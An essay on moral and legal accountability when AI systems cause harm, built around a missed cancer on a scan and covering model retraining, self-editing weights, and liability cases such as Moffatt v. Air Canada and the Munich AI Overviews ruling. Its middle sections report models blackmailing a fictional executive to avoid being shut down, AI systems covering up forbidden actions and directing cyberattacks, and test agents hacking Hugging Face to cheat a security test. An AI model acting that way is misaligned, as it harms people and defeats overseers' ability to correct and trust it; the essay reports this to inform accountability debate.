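Even if a future machine could take complaints as reasons, most of Vallor and Vierkant's concerns would remain. They define an autonomous system to include the people who design, sell, run and regulate it as well as the software. These people can already feel remorse and learn from it. Vallor and Vierkant think the bigger problem is that the work is organised so that these people don't have to.

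One of their examples is an airline desk agent. Ten years ago, she could call operations and argue for a stranded passenger, or offer him a choice of flights. Today software does the rebooking and traces lost bags, and often she can only point the passenger to an app. He is justifiably furious, but they both know that she didn't cause the problem and can't fix it, so he can't fairly direct his anger at her.

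The desk agent has plenty at stake in the ordinary sense. Passengers can shout at her, she feels bad, and she may lose her job if enough of them complain. But she has no power over the outcome, so she learns nothing from her exposure, except perhaps to care less. Vallor and Vierkant think this also does her a moral injury, because the situation calls for help she can't give. She is vulnerable, yet the passenger still has nobody to hold accountable, so vulnerability can't fully explain accountability, and control may matter after all.

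In another of Vallor and Vierkant's examples, one person types a short description into an image generator and picks the best result. When critics complain that the picture copies other artists' work without credit, the person is often indifferent. Vallor and Vierkant say the same artist would be ashamed if caught stealing directly from a colleague. They base this on conversations they have seen online, so it is weak evidence of how people in general react. If they are right, though, using an AI system can make people less responsive to criticism even when only one person is involved and is free to throw the picture away.

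One possible solution is to improve the character of the whole organisation. Mandi Astola argues that groups can develop stable good traits, and that this may prevent more harm than assigning blame for the past. Vallor and Vierkant doubt that this is enough. Astola's responsible groups have a shared identity, whereas several organisations usually build and run an AI system between them. Even at an admirable airline, the desk agent might only be able to say that everyone is very sorry and will try to do better. Vallor and Vierkant say they don't yet have a solution, but they expect it to resemble whatever works for large institutions in general, because companies and bureaucracies distanced people from those they harmed long before AI.

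The radiologist could end up in the position of either the clinician or the desk agent. If she has time to read each scan herself and the authority to overrule the system, it makes sense for the patient to direct his anger at her, and facing it may make her a better doctor. If the hospital gives her forty seconds a scan and asks her to explain every disagreement with the software, she can still apologise to him, but the people who could change how the next scan is read won't be there to hear him.

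## Do AI systems change in response to the consequences of their decisions?

The AI system that missed the patient's cancer will read the next scan the same way unless someone changes the system. The same is true of most language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, which in a large language model are billions of numbers. During training, the developer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's answers improve, then usually freezes them before release. Thousands of copies with identical weights may run at once, and answering questions doesn't change the weights in any of them.

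### Five ways to change a model

Telling a language model that it is wrong is the quickest way to change what it does. If a doctor types a correction, the model's next reply will usually reflect it, because the software feeds the earlier conversation back into the model each time. But the correction is only part of the text the model reads. As Hernández-Lobato (2026) explains in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, the system rereads such information on every request and discards it afterwards. Another doctor who asks the same question that afternoon will probably get the original wrong answer.

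Some assistants also have a stored memory, meaning the software saves notes and adds them to the start of later conversations. A note might record that a faint mark near the collarbone turned out to be a tumour, and a copy that processes the note may be more careful. Copies at other hospitals don't receive the note, and if someone deletes it, the old behaviour returns.

Retraining changes a model's weights. The developer collects cases reported as errors, pairs each with the right answer, and adjusts the weights until the model gets more of them right. Every hospital that installs the new weights gets the change.

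Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses scores instead of the right answers used in ordinary retraining. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times, and a checking program gives four attempts a score of 1 and six a score of 0. In a simple version of the method, training compares each score with the average, 0.4. It makes each successful attempt more likely, with a strength of 0.6, and each failure less likely, with a strength of 0.4. Engineers call the score a "reward", but the model doesn't gain anything it can keep or use later. Most of this training happens on practice tasks before release, so the consequences that shape the model come mostly from practice decisions.

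Finally, withdrawing the model doesn't change its weights, even though it can look like dismissal. The developer can switch the model on again or sell it to another hospital.

| Way of changing | What changes | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in a conversation | One running copy, until the conversation ends | Whoever is using it | Seconds |
| Stored memory | The notes that later conversations draw on | The user or the software, within limits the developer sets | Seconds |
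| Retraining on errors | The weights, in every copy that gets the update | The developer | Minutes to weeks of training, plus time to collect errors and test the result |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights, as above | The developer, who picks the tasks and the scoring | Often days or weeks |
| Withdrawal | Whether the model runs at all | The hospital or the developer | As little as a day |

When an AI system misses a tumour on a scan, the patient's outcome changes the system's weights only if people complete every one of several steps. Somebody has to find the tumour, which may take a year, and somebody has to retrieve the old scan and notice that the cancer was visible on it. The hospital then has to tell the developer, who has to decide that the error is worth acting on, train a new version and test it. A medical regulator may have to clear that version before the hospital installs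 it.

Even if everyone does their part, one scan among several hundred thousand will barely change the model's weights, so the developer would look for many similar ones. The radiologist may remember this scan for the rest of her career, but that isn't always an advantage, because one vivid case can lead a doctor to suspect the same rare tumour too often.

### Models that learn during use

By late 2026 several groups were trying to build models that keep learning after release, but this was not yet normal. In October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as "largely static". It proposed a "sleep" phase in which a model works new facts into its long-term knowledge. One obstacle to such learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights to fit new material makes the model worse at things it could already do.

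Hernández-Lobato proposes adding a small second network that turns what a user has just said into adjustments to the main model's weights and revises them as the conversation continues. A correction would then persist across turns without taking up space in the prompt.

In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, by Fan, He and colleagues, reported a model that can edit its own weights. The researchers gave the model, which has 27 billion weights, access to them, a set of graded answers and the means to run itself. It worked out why it was failing and edited the weights responsible, without any training. On 490 problems it had never seen, the edited model was 6.6 points more accurate. The work took hours on a single graphics chip. The researchers also gave the model a damaged copy of itself. It found and rewrote the damaged part, which raised the copy's accuracy on six image-based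 tests from 7 to 70 per cent. A much smaller model from the same family made no edits.

This is closer to a formative stake than ordinary retraining, because the model diagnoses its own fault and chooses the remedy. But the outcomes it responds to are marks on test problems, which somebody has to supply. A scan reader with this ability couldn't learn from the missed cancer until someone told it the cancer was there. The edit also changes only one copy of the weights, so other copies of the original model would still have the fault.

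### Pain, points and being shut down

A model might also respond to a consequence before it happens, as people do when they avoid a fine. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simple game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, aiming for as many as possible. The prompt adds that picking 3 brings "a momentary feeling of pain". The researchers varied the pain's intensity on a scale from 1 to 10 in one version, and from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in another. They ran each prompt 50 times on nine models. When the prompt didn't mention pain, every model picked 3 every time.

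On the numerical scale, six of the nine models became less likely to pick 3 as the pain increased. Each extra point on the pain scale cut the odds of picking 3 by about 94 per cent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 10 per cent in the smallest Llama model. Three models mostly took the points when the pain was low and mostly gave them up once it passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. In a second experiment, picking 2 brought pleasure instead. GPT-4o gave up points when the pleasure was high enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

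The penalty for picking 3 is only a sentence in the prompt, so nothing painful happens to the model. The models also learned from huge amounts of human writing about pain. Keeling and colleagues think the game supports the idea that some models represent, in some detail, how strongly pain and pleasure motivate behaviour. They don't offer it as a test of whether a model can feel. Some of the results also don't look like pain avoidance. Command R+ went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating", and Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78 per cent of the time when it was "extremely intense" but only 8 per cent when it was "excruciating". These are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent. Each run started afresh, so the game couldn't show whether a model learns from a penalty.

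Threatening a model with a loss can also make it behave worse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran tests using a fictional scenario in which a model working as an office assistant reads that its employer is about to decommission it and that Kyle, the man carrying this out, is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) prints an example of the reasoning, in which the model's goal was to serve American interests and being shut down would prevent it from doing so. This goal gave the model a functional stake in continuing to run, which it protected by threatening Kyle.

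Anthropic responded by training its models differently. In a later example, the model considers blackmail, decides that the company is entitled to shut it down, and complies. This is safer, but it makes it harder to hold AI systems accountable through what they can lose. Developers have good reason to make a model care less about staying in use, but the less it cares, the less effective the threat of withdrawing it becomes. Arbel and colleagues' AI-run companies might avoid this problem, since their managers have to protect only their money. But a manager that wanted money badly enough might blackmail whoever was about to fine it.

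### How far the training carries over

A developer that retrains a model on one kind of mistake also wants to prevent related mistakes that nobody has reported yet. Kutasov and colleagues measured how well retraining does this, using three fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average.

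The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples with an instruction to think carefully about ethics, which they removed before training. In these examples the AI tended to explain its values as well as behave properly. Finally, they tried a different kind of material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

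| Training material | Amount, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as a set of test-like material 28 times its size. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. Stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the constitution also helped. In one experiment, a large set of these stories and documents cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though most of the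 stories were unrelated to blackmail.

Training on near-copies of the tests was inefficient and, worse, improved the test scores without improving the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

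When a court or regulator orders a developer to fix a fault, testing only for the original mistake can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose the developer retrains the scan reader on tumours near the collarbone and shows that it now finds them. Even if the demonstration is honest, the system might still miss tumours behind the heart.

Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, is less encouraging. Lindsey says that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also says that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues'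 results, because they found some training that carries over but didn't show that it carries over everywhere. Their results also came from older models and mostly from fictional tests.

Training can be very fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the scores and tried again. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked in broader audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

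But the agents started from public tests that already measured each failure. Someone would have to recognise the missed cancer as an example of a type of failure, and build a test for that type, before this process could be applied to it. And if AI agents make the corrections, a model can improve without even its engineers learning much from the mistake.

### Which system has learned?

It is often unclear what people mean by "the AI" when they say it has learned from a mistake. The running copy of a model that clears a patient's scan probably finishes a few seconds later, so it cannot learn anything from a tumour found the following year.

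The weights are a better candidate, but they don't determine behaviour on their own. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons for three language models on rules about fairness and cheating. One version taught the usual rules and another taught roughly their opposites. The models then faced dilemmas, such as what an assistant should do when it discovers that its user is hiding an addiction from a partner. Those trained on the reversed rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest, whereas the originals had appealed to safety. But a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation, could override the training. Even if a developer retrained a model to flag doubtful scans, a hospital tired of false alarms could therefore instruct its copies to be less cautious.

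A model's behaviour can also depend on the character it plays. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a story where the AI had another name than in one where it was called Claude. They also found that trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Some of the good behaviour produced by training apparently depended on the name Claude.

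A developer may also replace the model altogether. Anthropic discovered many of these problems in its Claude 4 models and applied what it learned to later ones, beginning with Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the same tests. The model that behaves better is therefore not quite the model that misbehaved. The company lasted from one model to the next and changed what it did, much as a medical school might improve its course because a former student made a terrible mistake. The new students may be better doctors as a result, but the former student has not learned anything from the change.

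### Accountability, correction or repair?

People repair a broken thermostat rather than condemn it. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) takes this example from earlier work and argues that condemning a machine would make sense only if it were committed to a norm, which is more than a habit of following it. Someone committed to a norm can still break it, but is ready to accept criticism for doing so and to try to do better. Training a system until it behaves correctly isn't enough, because that can produce correct behaviour without commitment.

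He thinks an AI system could have commitments, and that we could detect them without looking inside it. The test is whether the system finds a different way to pursue a goal as well as it can when its own limits change. A radiologist whose eyesight is getting worse might take longer over each scan or ask a colleague to check her work. If a scan reader suddenly had half its usual computing power, it would count in the system's favour if it referred more scans to a human, but not if it just missed more tumours.

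One objection is that ordinary software can adapt like this. A video player lowers the picture quality when the computer is busy, and nobody thinks it is committed to entertaining us. Fleig-Goldstein could answer that the player has one fixed response to one problem, whereas a committed agent would cope with many problems. But Fleig-Goldstein would then need to specify how many, and a system might still pass the test without caring what happens to the patient.

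By this standard, retraining today's scan reader looks like repair. Engineers find the fault and alter the weights, and the system never has to accept that it did anything wrong. Vallor and Vierkant would agree, since they think an agent has to change because it has been given reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training that included reasons changed behaviour in situations quite unlike the training. This makes the contrast with people less sharp, since it is some of what we would expect from a person who had understood a criticism. It doesn't prove understanding, and the reasons came from the developer's own material, not from anyone the model had harmed.

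The case for counting retraining as accountability rests on the purposes accountability serves. Cranefield and Oren note that, in Bovens's account, one of the main purposes is to make organisations learn. They also list four remedies that people expect when a public service fails: correcting the error, penalising those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure won't happen again. Human institutions are notoriously bad at preventing repeat failures, and retraining may do this better than any sanction on a person.

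Suppose the scan reader checks two million scans a year at 400 hospitals and misses a visible cancer in one of every 20,000, or 100 a year. A new version that halves the error rate would catch 50 more cancers a year, including some at hospitals that never reported a problem. Striking off the radiologist would affect only the scans she signs. If she signs 10,000 a year and misses cancers at the same rate, she would miss one every two years, and her replacement may be no better.

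Her colleagues might learn the wrong lesson from her case. Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people who know they may have to account for themselves become warier of change and take fewer risks. They expect rational software agents not to have this problem unless their designers build human biases into them. But retraining is also risky, because a bad update spreads as easily as a good one. A new version that finds more tumours near the collarbone but fewer behind the heart could reach all 400 hospitals in the same week.

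These are strong reasons to retrain the system, but they don't make retraining a form of accountability. The developer could notice the fault itself and release a new version overnight without telling anyone. Future patients would be safer, but nobody would have explained anything or faced any questions, so on Bovens's definition nobody would have been held to account. If a regulator instead made the developer explain the missed cancer, ordered it to retrain the system and tested the new version on other kinds of tumour, the retraining would be one consequence of holding the developer to account.

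The system could still take part. Nguyen and colleagues suggest treating a model as a "proxy actor", whose stated reasons auditors can trace to the underlying data. They don't claim that the model is a moral agent, and they accept that its stated reasons may not be what produced the decision. An auditor who reads those reasons may still learn a good deal about how the developer trained the model, which helps when questioning the developer.

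When an AI system misses a tumour on a scan today, its developer decides whether to change the system, and may conclude that a new version would cost more than the complaints. A future system might find out what happened to the patient, work out why it missed the tumour, and rewrite its own weights to take more care with other people. That would be much harder to dismiss as mere repair, like fixing a thermostat.

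## Is it enough that an institution answers for the decision?

Suppose the developer does retrain the scan reader, and everything else that should follow a missed cancer follows too. The patient finds out what happened and gets enough money to look after his family. A court rules against the hospital, and the next version of the software finds tumours like his. But nobody involved is troubled by the mistake. On one view, the sufficiency view, the patient has still had all the accountability worth having.

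People who think it is enough for an institution to answer for the decision start by asking what accountability is for. Most answers can be grouped into five purposes, and organisations can serve all of them.

| Purpose | Who could serve it | What they would do about the missed scan |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Hospital and developer | Retrieve the scan, run it through the same version of the software, and tell the patient what went wrong |
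| Compensation | The hospital's insurer | Pay for his care and lost earnings |
| Deterrence | Courts and insurers | Make careless hospitals and developers pay damages and higher premiums |
| Correction | Regulator and developer | Order a new version and test it on other kinds of tumour |
| Public judgment | Court | Rule openly on whether the hospital and the developer took proper care |

Holding an institution accountable doesn't require anyone to feel remorse. A radiologist who felt terrible about the scan still couldn't pay for the patient's care or repair the software. Public judgment most resembles moral blame, but a court can compare what the hospital did with what a careful hospital would have done, without finding out how anyone there feels.

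Deterrence can work without remorse too. Suppose a developer's software reads two million scans a year and misses 100 visible cancers. If every patient whose cancer was missed received $500,000, the misses would cost the developer $50 million a year, and a new version that halved them would save $25 million. The developer would spend $10 million on that version even if nobody there cared about patients. But if only one patient in ten ever found out and claimed, the saving would fall to $2.5 million, and the developer would keep the old version.

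A defender of the sufficiency view can answer that this calls for better institutions. A regulator could make hospitals check old scans whenever they find a cancer. An engineer with a conscience wouldn't help much here, because she wouldn't know about the other ninety patients either.

### Are computers easier to hold to account?

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues that the IBM page has things backwards. He imagines a company treating its employees the way companies treat software. Martha keeps giving wrong answers, so her boss performs brain surgery on her and she improves. Bill has become slightly slow, so the boss kills him and replaces him with someone half a second faster. Treating people this way would be monstrous, but engineers routinely do the equivalent to programs. Masley thinks that people who say a computer can't be held accountable really mean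 that nobody can punish it socially. He regards social punishment as a clumsy way to improve behaviour, and thinks there are more direct ways to do it with computers.

His main example is a cat that one of Waymo's driverless cars ran over in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers kill 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of these drivers leave before anyone can read the number plate, whereas a Waymo has cameras all round it and the company's name on the side.

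That is a good argument for correction, but Waymo is the one that has to answer for the cat. The example also depends on people seeing what happened. People notice a dead cat in the street at once, but they may not notice a missed tumour for a year, and by then the hospital and the developer hold all the records. Constant surveillance of the software helps the patient only if someone makes the hospital and the developer hand over those records.

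One of Masley's readers argued that a driver's account of an accident may be partly reconstructed but draws on thinking that did take place, whereas an AI system might produce a plausible story unconnected with its computation. Vallor and Vierkant would probably say that this gives the driver's account too much credit. In any case, an institution doesn't have to rely on the system's explanations. Testers can run thousands of similar scans through the software to see which tumours it misses, and they can't do that with a radiologist.

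### What is the problem supposed to be?

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that nobody is morally responsible for some harms done by AI systems, and asks what people lose as a result. She reviews the main theories of what blame and praise are for and reduces their purposes to two: encouraging people to behave responsibly, which prevents harm, and getting wrongdoers to deal with the harm they have done, by apologising, making repairs or changing their ways.

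She thinks people can achieve both without blame, and she repeats that blame can get in the way of moral understanding. Demands for amends also fall hardest on wrongdoers with little money or support. When they can't put things right, people blame them again for that.

Gogoshin points out that nobody can demand genuine remorse. A tribunal could make the radiologist write the patient an apology, but it couldn't make her mean it. If accountability required genuine remorse, it would often fail with human wrongdoers too.

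The philosopher Peter Königs raised a similar doubt in 2022. In Gogoshin's summary, Königs complains that writers on responsibility gaps don't define the gaps clearly enough, and he finds no great cause for concern once they are defined. He also answers Danaher's fear that people will lose faith in courts that can't find anyone guilty. Courts can justify sanctions by their future effects, and he thinks such sanctions can satisfy the public's desire for justice. This is partly a prediction about the public, and the anger at bankers after 2008 doesn't refute it, because people believed there were guilty individuals to punish.

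Gogoshin would put most of the effort in before anything goes wrong. Everyone with a legitimate interest in an AI system should be told what it does and how often and how badly it fails, and have a say in whether to use it. They should agree only if the system is needed and serves the public. If it then makes a mistake, they look together for the cause rather than for someone to blame, as Toyota's factories learned to do.

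In the hospital, patients' representatives might have agreed to software that misses one visible cancer in every 20,000 scans because radiologists working alone miss more. The man whose cancer it missed would then have suffered from a risk that people like him had knowingly accepted. That agreement has some value, but he may have had no say in it, and Gogoshin leaves open who counts as a legitimate stakeholder and when a system counts as necessary. On Bovens's definition, an agreement made beforehand is consultation rather than accountability. If the hospital later halved the time its radiologists had to check each scan, the patient would need a forum that could find this out and act on it.

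### Too many people to answer

Other defenders of the sufficiency view say that responsibility for AI isn't missing. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks there is too much of it, in the sense of answerability. For a person to be morally answerable for a harm, he says, it is enough that they caused it or helped to cause it, and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. They needn't have been at fault.

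Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They can ask him to explain what happened and to assure them that he took care, and he owes them a reply, though a short one may do. Kiener argues that the best explanation of this duty is that the driver is answerable for the death, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Shoemaker disagrees, because the death doesn't reflect any judgment the driver made about what mattered.

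With AI, many people can meet the same condition. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a driverless car speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. In fog, the sensors mistake a brief gap for a clear road, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither Carol nor Dan was careless. In Kiener's view, both are answerable for the whole crash, and so are any testers, designers and regulators whose work contributed to it. He thinks adding more people may affect how strong each person's duty to answer is, but doesn't remove it.

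So the problem of many hands returns in another form. The victim can't question forty people, but singling one out would be arbitrary and unfair. Kiener suggests that a suitably placed person could volunteer. When the hospital installed its scan reader, the medical director could have announced that she would answer for its mistakes. She would already have been answerable as one of the forty, but her announcement would make it fair for a patient to come to her first.

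Kiener doubts that people would still need blame if they had a fair and workable system like this. He says blame may be appropriate when an investigation finds someone at fault, but he doesn't think the investigation should set out to establish fault.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

All this assumes that there is an institution, or at least a person, to answer for the decision. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems roughly as English law once sorted dogs and their wild relatives. They would classify a system by how dangerous it is and whether it has an owner who can control it and answer for it. Weinstock explains the scheme in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, gives further examples.

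| Animal | Danger | Owner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

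Hilyard Nichols had already compared AI systems with dogs in a law review note, and the comparison fits the sufficiency view. The victim of a dog bite sues the owner, and the case doesn't depend on whether the dog is sorry. Weinstock admires the thoroughness of the Charter of the Forest, a medieval English law that required people living in the royal forests to have three claws cut from each large dog's forefoot so that it couldn't chase the king's deer. Owners who hadn't done this were fined.

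The hospital's scan reader counts as a pit bull under this scheme, so the hospital has to answer for it, and it needs closer regulation than a chatbot would. The scheme is harder to apply to wolves, which have no owner to answer for them. Weinstock expects some tasks to pass through so many thousands of layers of agents that nobody can connect the last agent's actions with any human being. Other agents may keep running after their owners have forgotten them.

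Some of the agents in these examples seem to have owners, which makes them more like lost dogs than wolves. Farrar mentions agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026, which got onto the internet to cheat on a security test and hacked the Hugging Face platform. OpenAI built those agents and ran the test, so it was their owner throughout. Somebody presumably also set up the agent that empties wallets, even if that person can't be found. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry its owner's identity, as a dog does on its collar. That would help when owners are hiding. If an agent had no owner, the victim would have nobody to sue, and the sufficiency view would be of little help unless the state or an insurer paid.

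### Making the owner answer

Courts and legislators have mostly made the institution answer for the decision. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly suggested that Moffatt could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

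In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal wrote that "in effect" this made the airline's chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", words that many accounts of the case attribute to Air Canada. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Low (2024) quotes the tribunal's paragraph in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other lawyers. In the same email discussion, Hedley (2024) warns that the decision was low-level and analysed the problem only superficially.

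California has made this principle law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in a letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), that AI systems have no insurance or bank accounts, so if a company could shift the blame to one, the injured person would get nothing and the company would have less reason to be careful. The letter compares the company to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't blame the dog.

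The statute does less than it may seem to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) notes that no defendant was known to have won with this argument and that injured people must still prove every part of their case. The state's Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet worried that the bill might stop companies from presenting any evidence about what an AI system did. The final text therefore still lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault.

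In California, then, neither the hospital nor the developer could argue that the software missed the tumour on its own. But the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen it missing a tumour in that position, and the hospital could blame the radiologist. If the patient sued for negligence and everyone turned out to have taken reasonable care, he would probably lose. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the same difficulty with AI agents, which can cause harm in ways that the user didn't fully choose and the developer didn't specifically foresee.

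The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with part of this problem. It applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove the defect or its connection with the injury, the court can presume either one, provided it is likely.

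The patient would still have to prove a defect, roughly that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Software that misses one tumour in 20,000 scans might still do better than most radiologists, so a single miss may not prove a defect. The directive also deals with manufacturers and sellers, so it doesn't cover a claim that the hospital misused software that worked properly.

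A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped with that claim. It covered cases in which someone was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames the hospital therefore depends on the law of his own country.

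### Google's own words

A German case shows how much a court can decide without looking for anyone who meant what an AI system wrote. Two publishing companies in Munich sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above its search results. In January 2026, a search for the name of one of their businesses and the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began with "Yes" and connected the publishers with disreputable firms they had nothing to do with. Google's own search box suggested that combination of words. The first source the summary cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

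Google argued that it was only a search engine, and that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. German courts have generally held search engines liable for other people's content only after somebody reports an obvious violation. LG München I (2026), a regional court, rejected both of Google's arguments in a judgment dated 28 May and treated the summaries as Google's own content.

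PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the reasons. The summaries used their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. If Google weren't responsible for those claims, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the other websites never made them.

The court also remarked that the opinion in the summary did not express anyone's belief and was only "the result of an algorithm", but it still held Google responsible. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, though the publishers lost on two statements.

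Google said it would appeal, so the ruling isn't final. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees several German courts reaching the same conclusion through different reasoning, and expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in a case from Hamm. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary, but it dismissed the case because the summary wasn't false.

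In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) welcomes the Munich ruling and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, making a company liable for their mistakes just as it is for those of its human writers. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace doctors and lawyers with AI systems just to escape liability. In a later essay, Schneier accuses AI companies of wanting "agency without accountability", because they claim free speech protection for a chatbot's words but blame the machine when those words do harm.

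### Paying without admitting anything

By the time the Munich court ruled, Google's summary had changed to warn users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that this made an order unnecessary. After the judgment, a spokesperson said that Google invests heavily in the quality of its summaries, according to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The publishers got a correction, a public judgment and most of their court costs, but the quoted statement doesn't mention them and contains no acknowledgment that Google wronged them.

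A publishing company may be satisfied when an institution answers for a decision, but a patient might want more. Suppose a hospital's insurer pays a cancer patient in full, on condition that he signs a paper saying the hospital admits nothing. The developer repairs the software in a routine update and sends him a clear technical report. He has his explanation and his money, and other patients are safer. The main objection to the view that institutional accountability is enough is that the hospital, insurer and developer can do all of this while treating his cancer as an expense.

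Kiener doubts that we need blame, but his account of the lorry driver supports this objection. He thinks the child's family is entitled to an answer from the driver himself, even if they already know exactly what happened and that he was careful. If the driver refuses, he disrespects them, which adds what Kiener calls an expressive harm to the harm he has already caused. The insurer can't give the patient this kind of answer, because it had nothing to do with the scan.

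Defenders of the sufficiency view can best respond by adding acknowledgement to the list of purposes and arguing that institutions can provide that too. The medical director could meet the patient, tell him that the hospital should have caught his cancer, and say what it will do differently. She could also publish this in writing. The driver also answers by doing things, such as explaining himself and recognising what the parents have lost, and he could do them without feeling much. The patient can check whether the director's statement is true and whether the hospital keeps its promises, but not whether she feels remorse.

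The director might instead write that she had found no clear evidence that anyone was careless, and the patient would be back where he started. So it matters what she says and whether she has the standing to say it. Her words carry more weight than the same words from a press officer because she helped decide how the hospital used the software and can change that. If the hospital again cuts the time for checking scans a month later, the patient will reasonably conclude that the apology was empty, whatever she felt when she made it.

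This response refutes the claim that acknowledgement needs remorse, but it relies on a particular person who took part in the decision and is willing to face the patient. If an institution only paid, explained and repaired, that person would still be missing.

### All that is possible, or all that is needed?

People who defend institutional accountability sometimes mean that it is all we can get when an AI system causes harm, and sometimes that it is all we need. Kiener makes a similar distinction when he says that a responsibility gap requires both that responsibility is absent and that it is needed. For example, nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this isn't a responsibility gap because nobody needs to be.

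The institution may be the only party that can be held accountable if everyone did their job carefully and the software failed in a way no one could have foreseen. But if the radiologist signed the report without opening the file, or a manager ignored warnings that forty seconds a scan was too little, that person can be held accountable too. Someone can also accept that only institutional accountability is possible and still find it inadequate, as Sparrow does when he argues against using autonomous weapons.

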